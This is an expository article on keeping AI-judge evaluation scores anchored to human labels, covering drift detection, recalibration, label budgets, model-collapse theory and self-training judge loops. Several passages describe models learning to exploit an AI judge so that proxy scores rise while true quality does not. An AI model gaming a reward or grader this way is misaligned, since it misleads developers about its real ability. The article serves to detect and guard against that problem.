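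Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through. The monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on chat answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 saved answers, regraded a quarter as often, it detected the switch in 4 of 60 runs on each. Too small a bank can also lead the developer to the wrong cause. When Li simulated a much stricter judge, the change showed up so slowly in the smaller bank that the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs on chat answers.

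Repeated checking is a problem for ordinary statistical tests. Li found that a test at the 5% level, repeated after every regraded answer, raised a false alarm in 75% of chat runs in which nothing had changed. Li's monitor instead works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each regraded answer multiplies it by

1 + λ × (deviation from the original average difference)

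where earlier results determine the size of the bet, λ. If the judge hasn't changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the developer looks. Li ran ten such bets on the chat answers (five criteria, each in two directions), so the total risk of a false alarm was at most 10%.

### Recalibrating without losing the reference point

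A judge can also lose accuracy without changing, because the answers it grades have changed. In the preprint *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had judges rate 500 turns of conversation with shopping chatbots and abruptly changed the mix of conversations after turn 214. At intervals, an AI model used recent human ratings to improve the judges' instructions.

In one set-up, which rewrote only the rubric, the judge's average error on a five-point scale was 0.37 just before the change, 58% lower than with the original instructions. Just after the change it rose to 0.66, 12% higher than with the original instructions, probably because recalibration had fitted the judge too closely to the earlier conversations. Further rewriting brought the error down to 0.52 by the end of the run, better than with the original instructions but worse than before the change.

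The timing of recalibration also affected the error. Recalibrating on a fixed schedule gave an average error of 0.53 over the whole run. Recalibrating whenever the error over the last 20 ratings reached 0.4 lowered the average to 0.47 but required more frequent rewriting. A slower trigger, with 50 ratings and a threshold of 0.6, gave 0.56. These differences come from three runs per setting, and the judge received accurate human ratings immediately after every turn. A developer that waits days for labels can't react as quickly.

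Recalibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another. In the preprint *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) asked eight small judges for the probability that an answer was correct, then corrected those probabilities using labels from a different kind of task. The table shows how often the correction made the probabilities worse. Temperature scaling adjusts only how extreme the probabilities are, while Platt scaling also adjusts their general level.

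| Correction | Labels from the old kind of task | 16 labels from the new kind of task |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

Even 16 relevant labels helped, and so did the simpler correction. Each result comes from only 24 test items, so the averages are more reliable than any single case.

A developer shouldn't adjust the judge to the raters and the raters to the judge at the same time. Suppose the judge passes 80% of a set of answers and the raters correctly pass 70%. The developer edits the judge's instructions to bring it closer to the raters, and also retrains the raters on cases where they disagreed with the judge. The judge and raters now agree perfectly, but they both pass 75% of the answers, which is 5 points too high.

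Comparing the two sets of grades reveals only the difference between their errors:

judge's score − raters' score = judge's error − raters' error

Adding 5 points to both the judge's error and the raters' error leaves the difference between their grades unchanged, so comparing those grades later cannot reveal the mistake. The developer should change the judge while holding the raters' standard fixed, and use the blind regrading of old items to check that the standard hasn't moved. If the raters need retraining, the developer should retrain them against labels from experts who have not seen the judge's grades.

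### Deciding on the response in advance

A developer that has just measured a 15-point improvement has a strong incentive to explain away a gap between the proxy and the anchor. It can limit the temptation by deciding, before it sees the scores, how it will respond to each result, and writing that down. The thresholds below are examples, and the right ones depend on how large an error the developer can tolerate.

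| Response, from mildest to most severe | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|
| Widen the reported interval | The 95% interval for the change in the gap excludes zero, and the cause is still unknown |
| Recalibrate the judge | The average grade on the frozen bank moves by more than 2 points, but the ranking is stable |
| Repair the tasks | An old model scores over 3 points higher on the new tasks than on the old ones, or an audit finds errors in more than 5% of tasks |
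| Return to an earlier checkpoint | Human grades fall by more than two standard errors while the proxy score rises |
| Withdraw the score | The judge can't separate good answers from flawed ones, a leak has left no usable anchor tasks, or the cause is still unknown after 30 days |

A widened interval should cover both scores and their sampling errors. In the running example, the interval for the change in the anchor score runs from −3 to +9 points, and the proxy score rose by 15 points, give or take one. The developer would report a change of between −3 and +16 points until it finds the cause. That range is too wide to be very useful, so the developer has a reason to investigate quickly.

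Recalibrating the judge doesn't change the model or the tasks. After repairing tasks, the developer has to rescore every version it wants to compare. Returning to an earlier checkpoint discards training that may have been expensive, so that decision relies on human grades and not only on a stronger AI judge. Going back also doesn't fix a bad reward, so the developer has to correct the judge or rubric before resuming training. The developer shouldn't use a withdrawn score to support claims about progress or safety until it has replaced the faulty part and measured again.

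More than one trigger may apply. If the judge has changed and the model has also exploited it, the developer needs to respond to both problems, because recalibration will correct the reported score but won't improve the answers.

The more checks a developer makes, the stricter the threshold for each should be. If nothing is wrong and a developer makes 20 independent checks at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each at the 0.25% level keeps that probability below 5%, but detecting a real problem then takes more data. Repeated checks of the anchor score also make the held-out set less reliable as an independent test, which is another reason to plan the number of checks.

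### When the scores agree but both are wrong

All these triggers require a visible change, but the proxy and anchor scores can both become wrong and still agree. Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 70%, while its proxy score rises from 70% to 76% because it has learned to exploit the judge. Meanwhile, 100 of the 500 anchor tasks leak, and the model answers all of them correctly. It still gets 70% of the other 400 right, so its anchor score also rises to (100 + 280) / 500 = 76%, matching the proxy score even though the model hasn't improved.

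Errors that AI judges share can have the same effect, as *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) and the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) both warn.

A judge's average can also match the human average even when the judge gets individual answers wrong. Afrin and Shihab construct a case in which a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. These probabilities are accurate on one task but reversed on another, where the answers given a 25% chance are correct 75% of the time and vice versa. Half of the answers are correct on both tasks, so the averages match on both. The developer should therefore compare the judge's grades with the human grades answer by answer.

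Both scores may also have reached a ceiling. If 3% of the tasks in each set have a wrong answer key, two models that answer everything correctly will score 97% on both sets, even if one of them could solve much harder tasks. Dietz describes another kind of ceiling in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*. Many search systems now use an AI judge internally to select their results, so their output increasingly matches what such judges score highly. A judge that ranked older systems correctly may then be unable to separate the best new ones. Dietz argues this without presenting a new experiment, and recommends fresh human judgments on current systems in every evaluation cycle.

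The developer therefore has to run some of the tests on a schedule, even when the scores agree. A sealed anchor batch would expose the leak in the example, and harder tasks would show whether the scores have reached a ceiling. The developer can also plant known errors, for example by changing one currency in each of 50 correct analyses. If the judge and the human graders pass the same 20, they agree partly because they both miss this kind of error.

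## How much anchoring is enough as generation grows

A developer's models can write and grade a million tasks in the time people need to label a few hundred. Suppose people used to label 500 of the developer's 10,000 AI-graded answers, or 5%. If the developer now generates a million answers, people would have to label 50,000 to keep the share at 5%.

As long as the model and the population of tasks stay the same, the developer doesn't need to keep the share constant. If people label n randomly chosen answers out of N and pass a share p of them, the standard error of the pass rate for the whole set is approximately

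SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 − n/N)

N appears only in the second factor, which is close to 1 unless people label a large part of the set. The table assumes a pass rate of 80%.

| AI-graded answers | Human labels | Share labelled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% | ±2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | ±3.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% | ±3.5 points |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5% | ±0.3 points |

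500 labels are almost as informative with a million answers as with 10,000. Labelling 5% of the million would take a hundred times as much work and narrow the interval to a tenth of its width, which few decisions require. Even the advantage in the first row disappears if the developer wants to know how the model does on such tasks in general, because the 1,000 answers are then only a sample.

### What makes the need grow

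When developers generate more, they usually train more model versions and cover more domains. Each new version needs its own labels because training can change the judge's error rates. Each new domain needs its own labels too, since an overall average can hide a problem in one domain. Suppose people label 500 answers spread evenly over five domains, and the model's pass rate falls by 10 points in one of them. The overall rate falls by only 2 points, which is within the interval of ±3.5 points.

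A developer that keeps choosing models by their scores on the same anchor tasks also has to replace those tasks eventually, even if it never adds a domain.

A better model also makes fewer errors, and rare errors are harder to study. The table shows how many labels per version a developer needs to detect, with 80% power, that a new version makes half as many errors as the old one.

| Error rate, old and new version | Labels needed per version |
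|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

Each time errors become ten times rarer, the developer needs roughly ten times as many labels to detect the same relative improvement. This matters most where a single error does serious harm. But if the developer only cares whether accuracy is within a few points of 99%, it needs fewer labels as errors become rarer, because the variance, p(1 − p) for an error rate p, shrinks.

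In the single-author preprint *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) derives a similar limit for calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. (This is unrelated to the calibration sets in earlier sections.) If m is the number of labels and ε is the model's error rate, no method can detect a calibration error as large as ε when m × ε is well below 1. For example, with 100 labels and one error per 1,000 answers, the sample has a 90% chance of containing no errors.

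Measuring calibration error precisely takes more labels still. Wang shows that, apart from a logarithmic factor, the smallest difference a random sample can reveal is of the order of

(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

where L limits how steeply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. Because of the cube root, halving this limit takes eight times as many labels, while halving the error of an accuracy estimate takes four times as many. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, with an error rate of 16% and L = 1.4, the formula gives about 2.5 percentage points (the preprint's text has 2.8). The corresponding limit for accuracy is 0.6 points. A developer that relies on a judge's stated probabilities therefore needs many more labels than one that only counts passes.

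### What a budget of 5,000 labels can support

Suppose the developer of the data-analysis model tests five domains in each of ten rounds, and people label 100 randomly chosen answers for each combination of domain and round. That makes 5,000 labels. At an hour per label, one expert would need nearly three years of full-time work.

With accuracy near 80%, the standard error in a cell is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so the developer knows the accuracy in each cell to within about 8 points. Pooling the five domains of a round gives 500 labels and narrows this to about 3.5 points. A change in accuracy between rounds is harder to measure than the accuracy in one round, because both rounds have sampling error.

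| Question | Smallest change found with 80% power |
|---|---|
| Did overall accuracy change between two rounds? | 7 points |
| Did accuracy in one domain change between two rounds? | 16 points |
| Did overall accuracy drift steadily over the ten rounds? | 5 points in total |
| Did accuracy in one domain drift steadily over the ten rounds? | 11 points in total |

These figures are for independent samples. Labelling answers to the same tasks in each round would lower the figures somewhat, as would combining the labels with a good judge's grades.

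This budget is enough to justify stopping a release after a large overall decline, or to show that a 15-point rise in the proxy score is mostly an artefact. It isn't enough for many everyday decisions. The developer would miss a 5-point fall between two rounds about half the time, and could not tell which of two domains is weaker if they differ by 5 points.

Testing many cells also creates false alarms, and 50 tests at the 5% level will produce at least one 92% of the time even if nothing is wrong. For all 50 intervals to be correct at once with 95% confidence, we would have to widen each to about ±13 points.

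The developer can get more from the same budget by holding some labels back. It could label 60 answers per cell, which gives intervals of about ±10 points. This uses 3,000 labels and leaves 2,000 for follow-up, enough to investigate five suspicious cells with 400 new labels each. The new labels narrow a cell's interval to about ±4 points. The developer should base its conclusion on them alone, because it picked the cell for its extreme result and part of that result was probably chance.

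The number of labels has to grow with the number of cells. Ten domains and twenty rounds make 200 cells, so the same precision takes 20,000 labels. If the developer still had only 5,000, each cell would get 25 labels and an interval of about ±16 points. Generating a hundred times as many answers within each cell would not increase the number of labels needed.

Before adding a domain, the developer should therefore ask whether it will ever make a decision about that domain alone. If not, the domain can join the pooled sample without 100 labels of its own.

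### How long a check stays valid

The budget assumes one check per round, but the right interval depends on how fast things change. Wang gives a simple rule. If a quantity changes by at most λ per unit of time and the developer can tolerate a change of δ, a check stays valid for

t = δ / λ

For example, if the drift is 1 point a month and the tolerance is 2 points, the developer has to repeat the check every two months. Wang calls this interval the "verification half-life", meaning the time until the drift could exceed the tolerance.

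The number of labels needed per month is the number per check divided by the time before a check expires. For calibration error, a check takes about L × ε / δ³ labels, so the rate is L × ε × λ / δ⁴. The preprint applies this formula to several fields, always with L = 1 and an error rate of 5%. For medical AI, it uses the drift and tolerance in the example above and gets about 3,100 labels a month. For financial trading, it uses a drift of 10 points a week and a tolerance of 1 point, so a check expires after 17 hours.

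Wang assumes these drift rates and presents no measurements, so the results show how the formula behaves but don't justify a schedule for a real medical or trading system.

The rule also leaves out part of the error. If a check is accurate to within δ and the developer then allows a drift of δ, the old result may be off by as much as 2δ when it expires. It is safer to set one total tolerance and divide it between sampling error and drift. The table does this for an accuracy near 80%, a total tolerance of 6 points and a drift of 1 point a month.

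| Precision of each check | Labels per check | Months between checks | Labels per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 246 | 1 | 246 |
| ±4 points | 384 | 2 | 192 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 3 | 228 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 4 | 384 |

The plan that needs the fewest labels per month allots two thirds of the tolerance to sampling error and one third to drift. The developer needs twice as many labels per month if the drift is twice as fast, and eight times as many if they halve the tolerance.

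To use any of this, the developer has to know the drift rate, which it can estimate only from earlier anchor measurements. In the running example, the gap between the proxy and anchor scores grew by 12 points, with an interval of roughly 6 to 18. If that happened between the first round and the tenth, the gap grew by an average of 1.3 points a round, but the average could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 2. With a tolerance of 3 points for drift, a check could stay valid for more than four rounds or for only one and a half.

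Drift may not be steady either. A provider can replace a judge overnight, and a model can suddenly learn to exploit a reward after hundreds of uneventful training steps. The developer should treat the calculated interval as a maximum and check again after any change to the judge, the rubric or the training method. The developer can regrade its frozen bank far more often.

### What theories of self-training say about human data

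Researchers have studied the related question of how much human data a model needs if it also trains on text that earlier models wrote. Training repeatedly on such text can lead to model collapse, in which each generation of the model is worse or less varied than the last.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the outcome depends on whether the original data stay in the training set. They analysed a sequence of linear regressions. Each one generates new data with random noise, and the next one learns from those data. If every generation's data replace the previous set, the error after n rounds is n times the error of the first model. If the new data join the old, the error is the first model's multiplied by

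1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from round i make up 1/i of the training set when they enter it, so their noise is weighted by 1/i², which shrinks fast enough to keep the sum bounded. The size of the training set alone doesn't explain the difference, because the error still grows without limit, though slowly, if the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each round.

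| Round | Original data's share if data accumulate | Error if data accumulate | Error with a growing, all-synthetic set | Error if data are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.5 | 2.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.6 | 5.2 | 100 |

Even as the share of original data falls towards zero, the error stays below 1.64 times its starting value. As with human labels, a fixed amount of outside data can remain useful while its share shrinks.

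Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. Accumulating data kept test error steady or lowered it, while replacing data raised it. The "real" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result shows the value of keeping a fixed starting set more than the value of human writing. In another experiment, with a model that generates pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared.

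*Preventing Model Collapse*, a 2026 preprint by Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, studies what ratio μ of new human data to new synthetic data guarantees stability. It represents a model as probabilities over n possible outputs. Adding human data to the training set moves these probabilities towards the human distribution, while adding synthetic data moves them towards the model's own output. The theorem states that if μ is above a threshold, the model ends up within a known distance of an equilibrium, and that this distance shrinks as μ grows.

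The threshold rises steeply when some outputs are rare. In the simplest case, all n outputs are equally likely, training introduces no error and the model generates text at temperature 1, meaning that it samples from its probabilities unchanged. The theorem then requires

μ > 2n²

With two possible outputs, such as heads and tails, that means more than eight human items for every synthetic one. With 100 outputs, it means more than 20,000.

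Such ratios would rule out synthetic data altogether, but the theorem only proves that they are sufficient. In this simplest case the preprint's own equation for the model's probabilities θ reduces to

rate of change of θ = μ × (human distribution − θ)

so the model converges to the human distribution for any μ above zero. The abstract describes the result as a guarantee about the minimum rate of human data, which is easy to misread as a proof that models collapse below the threshold. A developer can't take a usable ratio from it, even for training.

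### When a verifier takes the place of human data

Developers often filter synthetic data before training on them, for example with an AI judge. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study a model retrained on the synthetic examples that a verifier accepts. They prove for linear regression that, with enough verified data, the model converges to the verifier's "knowledge center", the set of values the verifier effectively treats as correct, so the model ends up with any bias the verifier has.

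The model can still improve for a while, which makes the problem easy to miss. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, the model's first estimate is 0, the verifier's estimate is 13, and each round halves the distance between the two estimates.

| Round | Model's estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 9.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
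| Eventually | 13 | 3 |

After the second round, the model gets worse in every round while its agreement with the verifier keeps improving. A developer who checked only the first two rounds would conclude that the verifier works very well.

In the theory, the verifier has to be more accurate when the first model was trained on more real data. One round of filtering helps if it removes more random error than the bias it adds. The first model's random error shrinks as its original data set grows, so there is less for the verifier to remove. Roughly, if the first model had four times as much real data, the verifier's bias can be only half as large before filtering does harm.

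Yi and colleagues tested this with a model that draws handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the model's images improved quickly before progress levelled off. The best retrained model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for a model trained directly on the 60,000 images. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to smaller gains, and the weakest made the images worse. The experiment shows that the outside information in the verifier limited how much retraining could improve the model, but it doesn't give a general threshold.

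### Where the analogy with evaluation breaks down

These theories are about mixing human data into training, whereas an anchor works only if the developer keeps it out of training. Therefore, no ratio of anchor tasks to AI-written tasks stabilises an evaluation the way human data stabilise a training set. The developer compares the two kinds of score rather than averaging them, so a million AI grades don't dilute 500 human labels, and the labels can expose a bias that all the grades share.

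Old data also lose value faster in evaluation than in the regressions. The regressions all estimate one fixed quantity, so the original data are as informative in round 100 as in round 1. In the budget above, the developer has 5,000 labels by the tenth round, but only the last 500 are about the current model. The other 4,500 still help measure the trend and check whether the judge has changed, but they can't show whether the current model's answers are right.

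Collapse affects a model's output and drift affects its score, so either can happen without the other. For example, a model may steadily improve while its judge becomes too lenient, so that its score rises more than the improvement justifies.

The result about verifiers carries over best, because an AI judge whose grades serve as the training reward is a kind of verifier. The model will tend to learn the judge's assessments, including the mistaken ones. Outside evidence is then needed to measure how far those assessments are from the truth. The number of labels this takes depends on the precision required, as in the budget, and not on how much training data the judge has filtered.

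### A loop that trains its own judge

If a fixed judge limits what a model can learn, the developer might let the judge learn too. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, a preprint from KAIST and Google DeepMind, describe such a system. It has three parts, and each round trains them in turn:

1. The Challenger writes tasks. Its reward is higher when the Judge gives the Solver's answers low scores, with penalties for repeating tasks and for faulty formatting.
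2. The Solver answers the tasks on which its scores vary most between attempts. Its reward is the Judge's score.
3. The Judge learns from pairs of answers in which one is presumably better because of how the system produced it.

The third step uses two kinds of answer pairs, neither of which requires a human label or the Judge's opinion. In the first, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer. In the second, the Challenger splits a task into smaller ones, the Solver answers each, and the Challenger combines the results. This combined answer ranks above the Solver's single-attempt answer.

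These rankings are plausible on average, but they can contain systematic errors. A combined answer will often be longer and cover more points, so the Judge could learn to prefer length. In the medical training runs described earlier, rewards for including more content led to longer answers with more false claims. The Judge learns a preference that runs through most of the pairs, whereas random ranking mistakes only slow its learning.

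Chu and colleagues trained J-Zero from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested it on outside benchmarks. It scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the alternative method on 11 benchmarks with checkable answers, most of them in mathematics, and 8.0 points higher on three benchmarks with no single correct answer. J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods got worse after two. Training the Judge along with the other parts worked better than keeping it fixed.

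The 4.2-point figure is more convincing because it comes from a benchmark with definite answers, where a grader's scores are less likely to reflect biases it shares with the Judge. The name "zero data" is a slight overstatement, because the Judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, so the system had outside information about quality before the first round.

J-Zero is good evidence that a model can improve for ten rounds without new human labels. But the researchers needed outside benchmarks to detect the improvement. The system's internal scores weren't enough, because the tasks get harder every round and the Judge that assigns the scores keeps changing. A rise could mean better answers or more lenient scoring. A loop can therefore improve with much less outside evidence than its developer needs to know that it has improved.

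### Letting a new judge in only after a human check

A more cautious design would let the judge change but test each proposed version on answers that people have labelled and that no part of the system has trained on. The number of labels then determines which changes the developer can safely accept.

Suppose the test uses 500 labelled answers, and exactly one of the two judges is right on 10% of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 1.4 points. If the developer accepts any new judge that scores at least as high as the old one, a judge that is really 2 points worse has about an 8% chance of being accepted, and one that is half a point worse has about a 36% chance.

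Small losses in accuracy can add up if the developer compares each judge only with its predecessor, so the developer should also compare each candidate with the original judge. A candidate whose accuracy is 4 points below the original's would pass that comparison only about 0.2% of the time, assuming new labelled answers for every test.

A stricter rule accepts only judges that are significantly better at the 5% level. It rejects nearly all the bad judges, but with 500 labels it also rejects about 70% of the judges that are really 2 points better. To accept such a judge 80% of the time, the developer needs about 2,000 labels.

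If the loop never stops, the developer can still limit the total risk of ever accepting a worse judge by making the tests gradually stricter. For example, it can allow a risk of 2.5% over all tests and give test k a fraction 1/(k(k + 1)) of that risk, since these fractions add up to 1. The number of labels needed per test then grows slowly. By the hundredth test, detecting an improvement of a given size takes about four times as many labels as a single test at the 2.5% level.

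The larger problem is that improvements tend to get smaller, which quickly raises the number of labels needed to detect them. In Wang's example, each round of corrections halves a model's calibration error, starting from 10 points, with an error rate of 5% and 14,000 labels. After four rounds, the developer can no longer confirm from these labels that another round has helped. The developer can then collect more labels, wait until several changes add up to a measurable improvement, or stop claiming progress.

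### Whether there is a minimum

Even a very good evaluation method can need outside evidence. Wang proves that without labels, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of a model's calibration error. In the worst case, the estimate will be wrong by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many answers an AI judge examines.

The proof compares two imaginary worlds. In both, the model receives the same questions and gives the same answers with the same confidence, but the correct answers differ. A method that uses only the questions and the model's output returns the same estimate in both worlds, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

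Wang's conclusion that self-evaluation provides "zero information" goes further than the proof. The proof treats the correct answers as free to vary, and often they aren't. For example, a judge that can do arithmetic can identify which of two sums is right. The theorem rules out a guarantee that makes no assumptions about the judge's abilities. The developer again has to test a particular judge against labels to find out whether it is capable enough.

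The preprint's experiments add little to the argument. They test whether a model's confidence correlates with the size of its calibration error, and in most cases find no statistically significant correlation. But several of the results, such as a correlation of −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, are what only three data points would give. With so few points, even a strong correlation would usually not be statistically significant.

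None of these works establishes a minimum rate of outside evidence for an evaluation that keeps changing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a July survey of 1,250 papers, suggests why a general minimum is hard to set. It ranks the signals that AI systems use to improve themselves, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom, and finds that stronger signals go with more convincing improvement. A sound proof checker needs hardly any human labels to confirm that a proof is valid, though people still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. A judge of business analyses, by contrast, needs labels for as long as the model or the judge keeps changing.

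The survey also shows how little experience there is to draw on. In nearly all the work it covers, people still audit the results of an automatic signal. Systems that rewrite their own standard of success without human review are rare, and the survey identifies reliable measurement of self-improvement as the least researched area. Its classification of papers is approximate, because one person did it and most of the papers are only months old. For now, a developer has to set its own anchoring rate based on the smallest error it would act on, the number of domains and versions it makes decisions about, and the drift it has measured.
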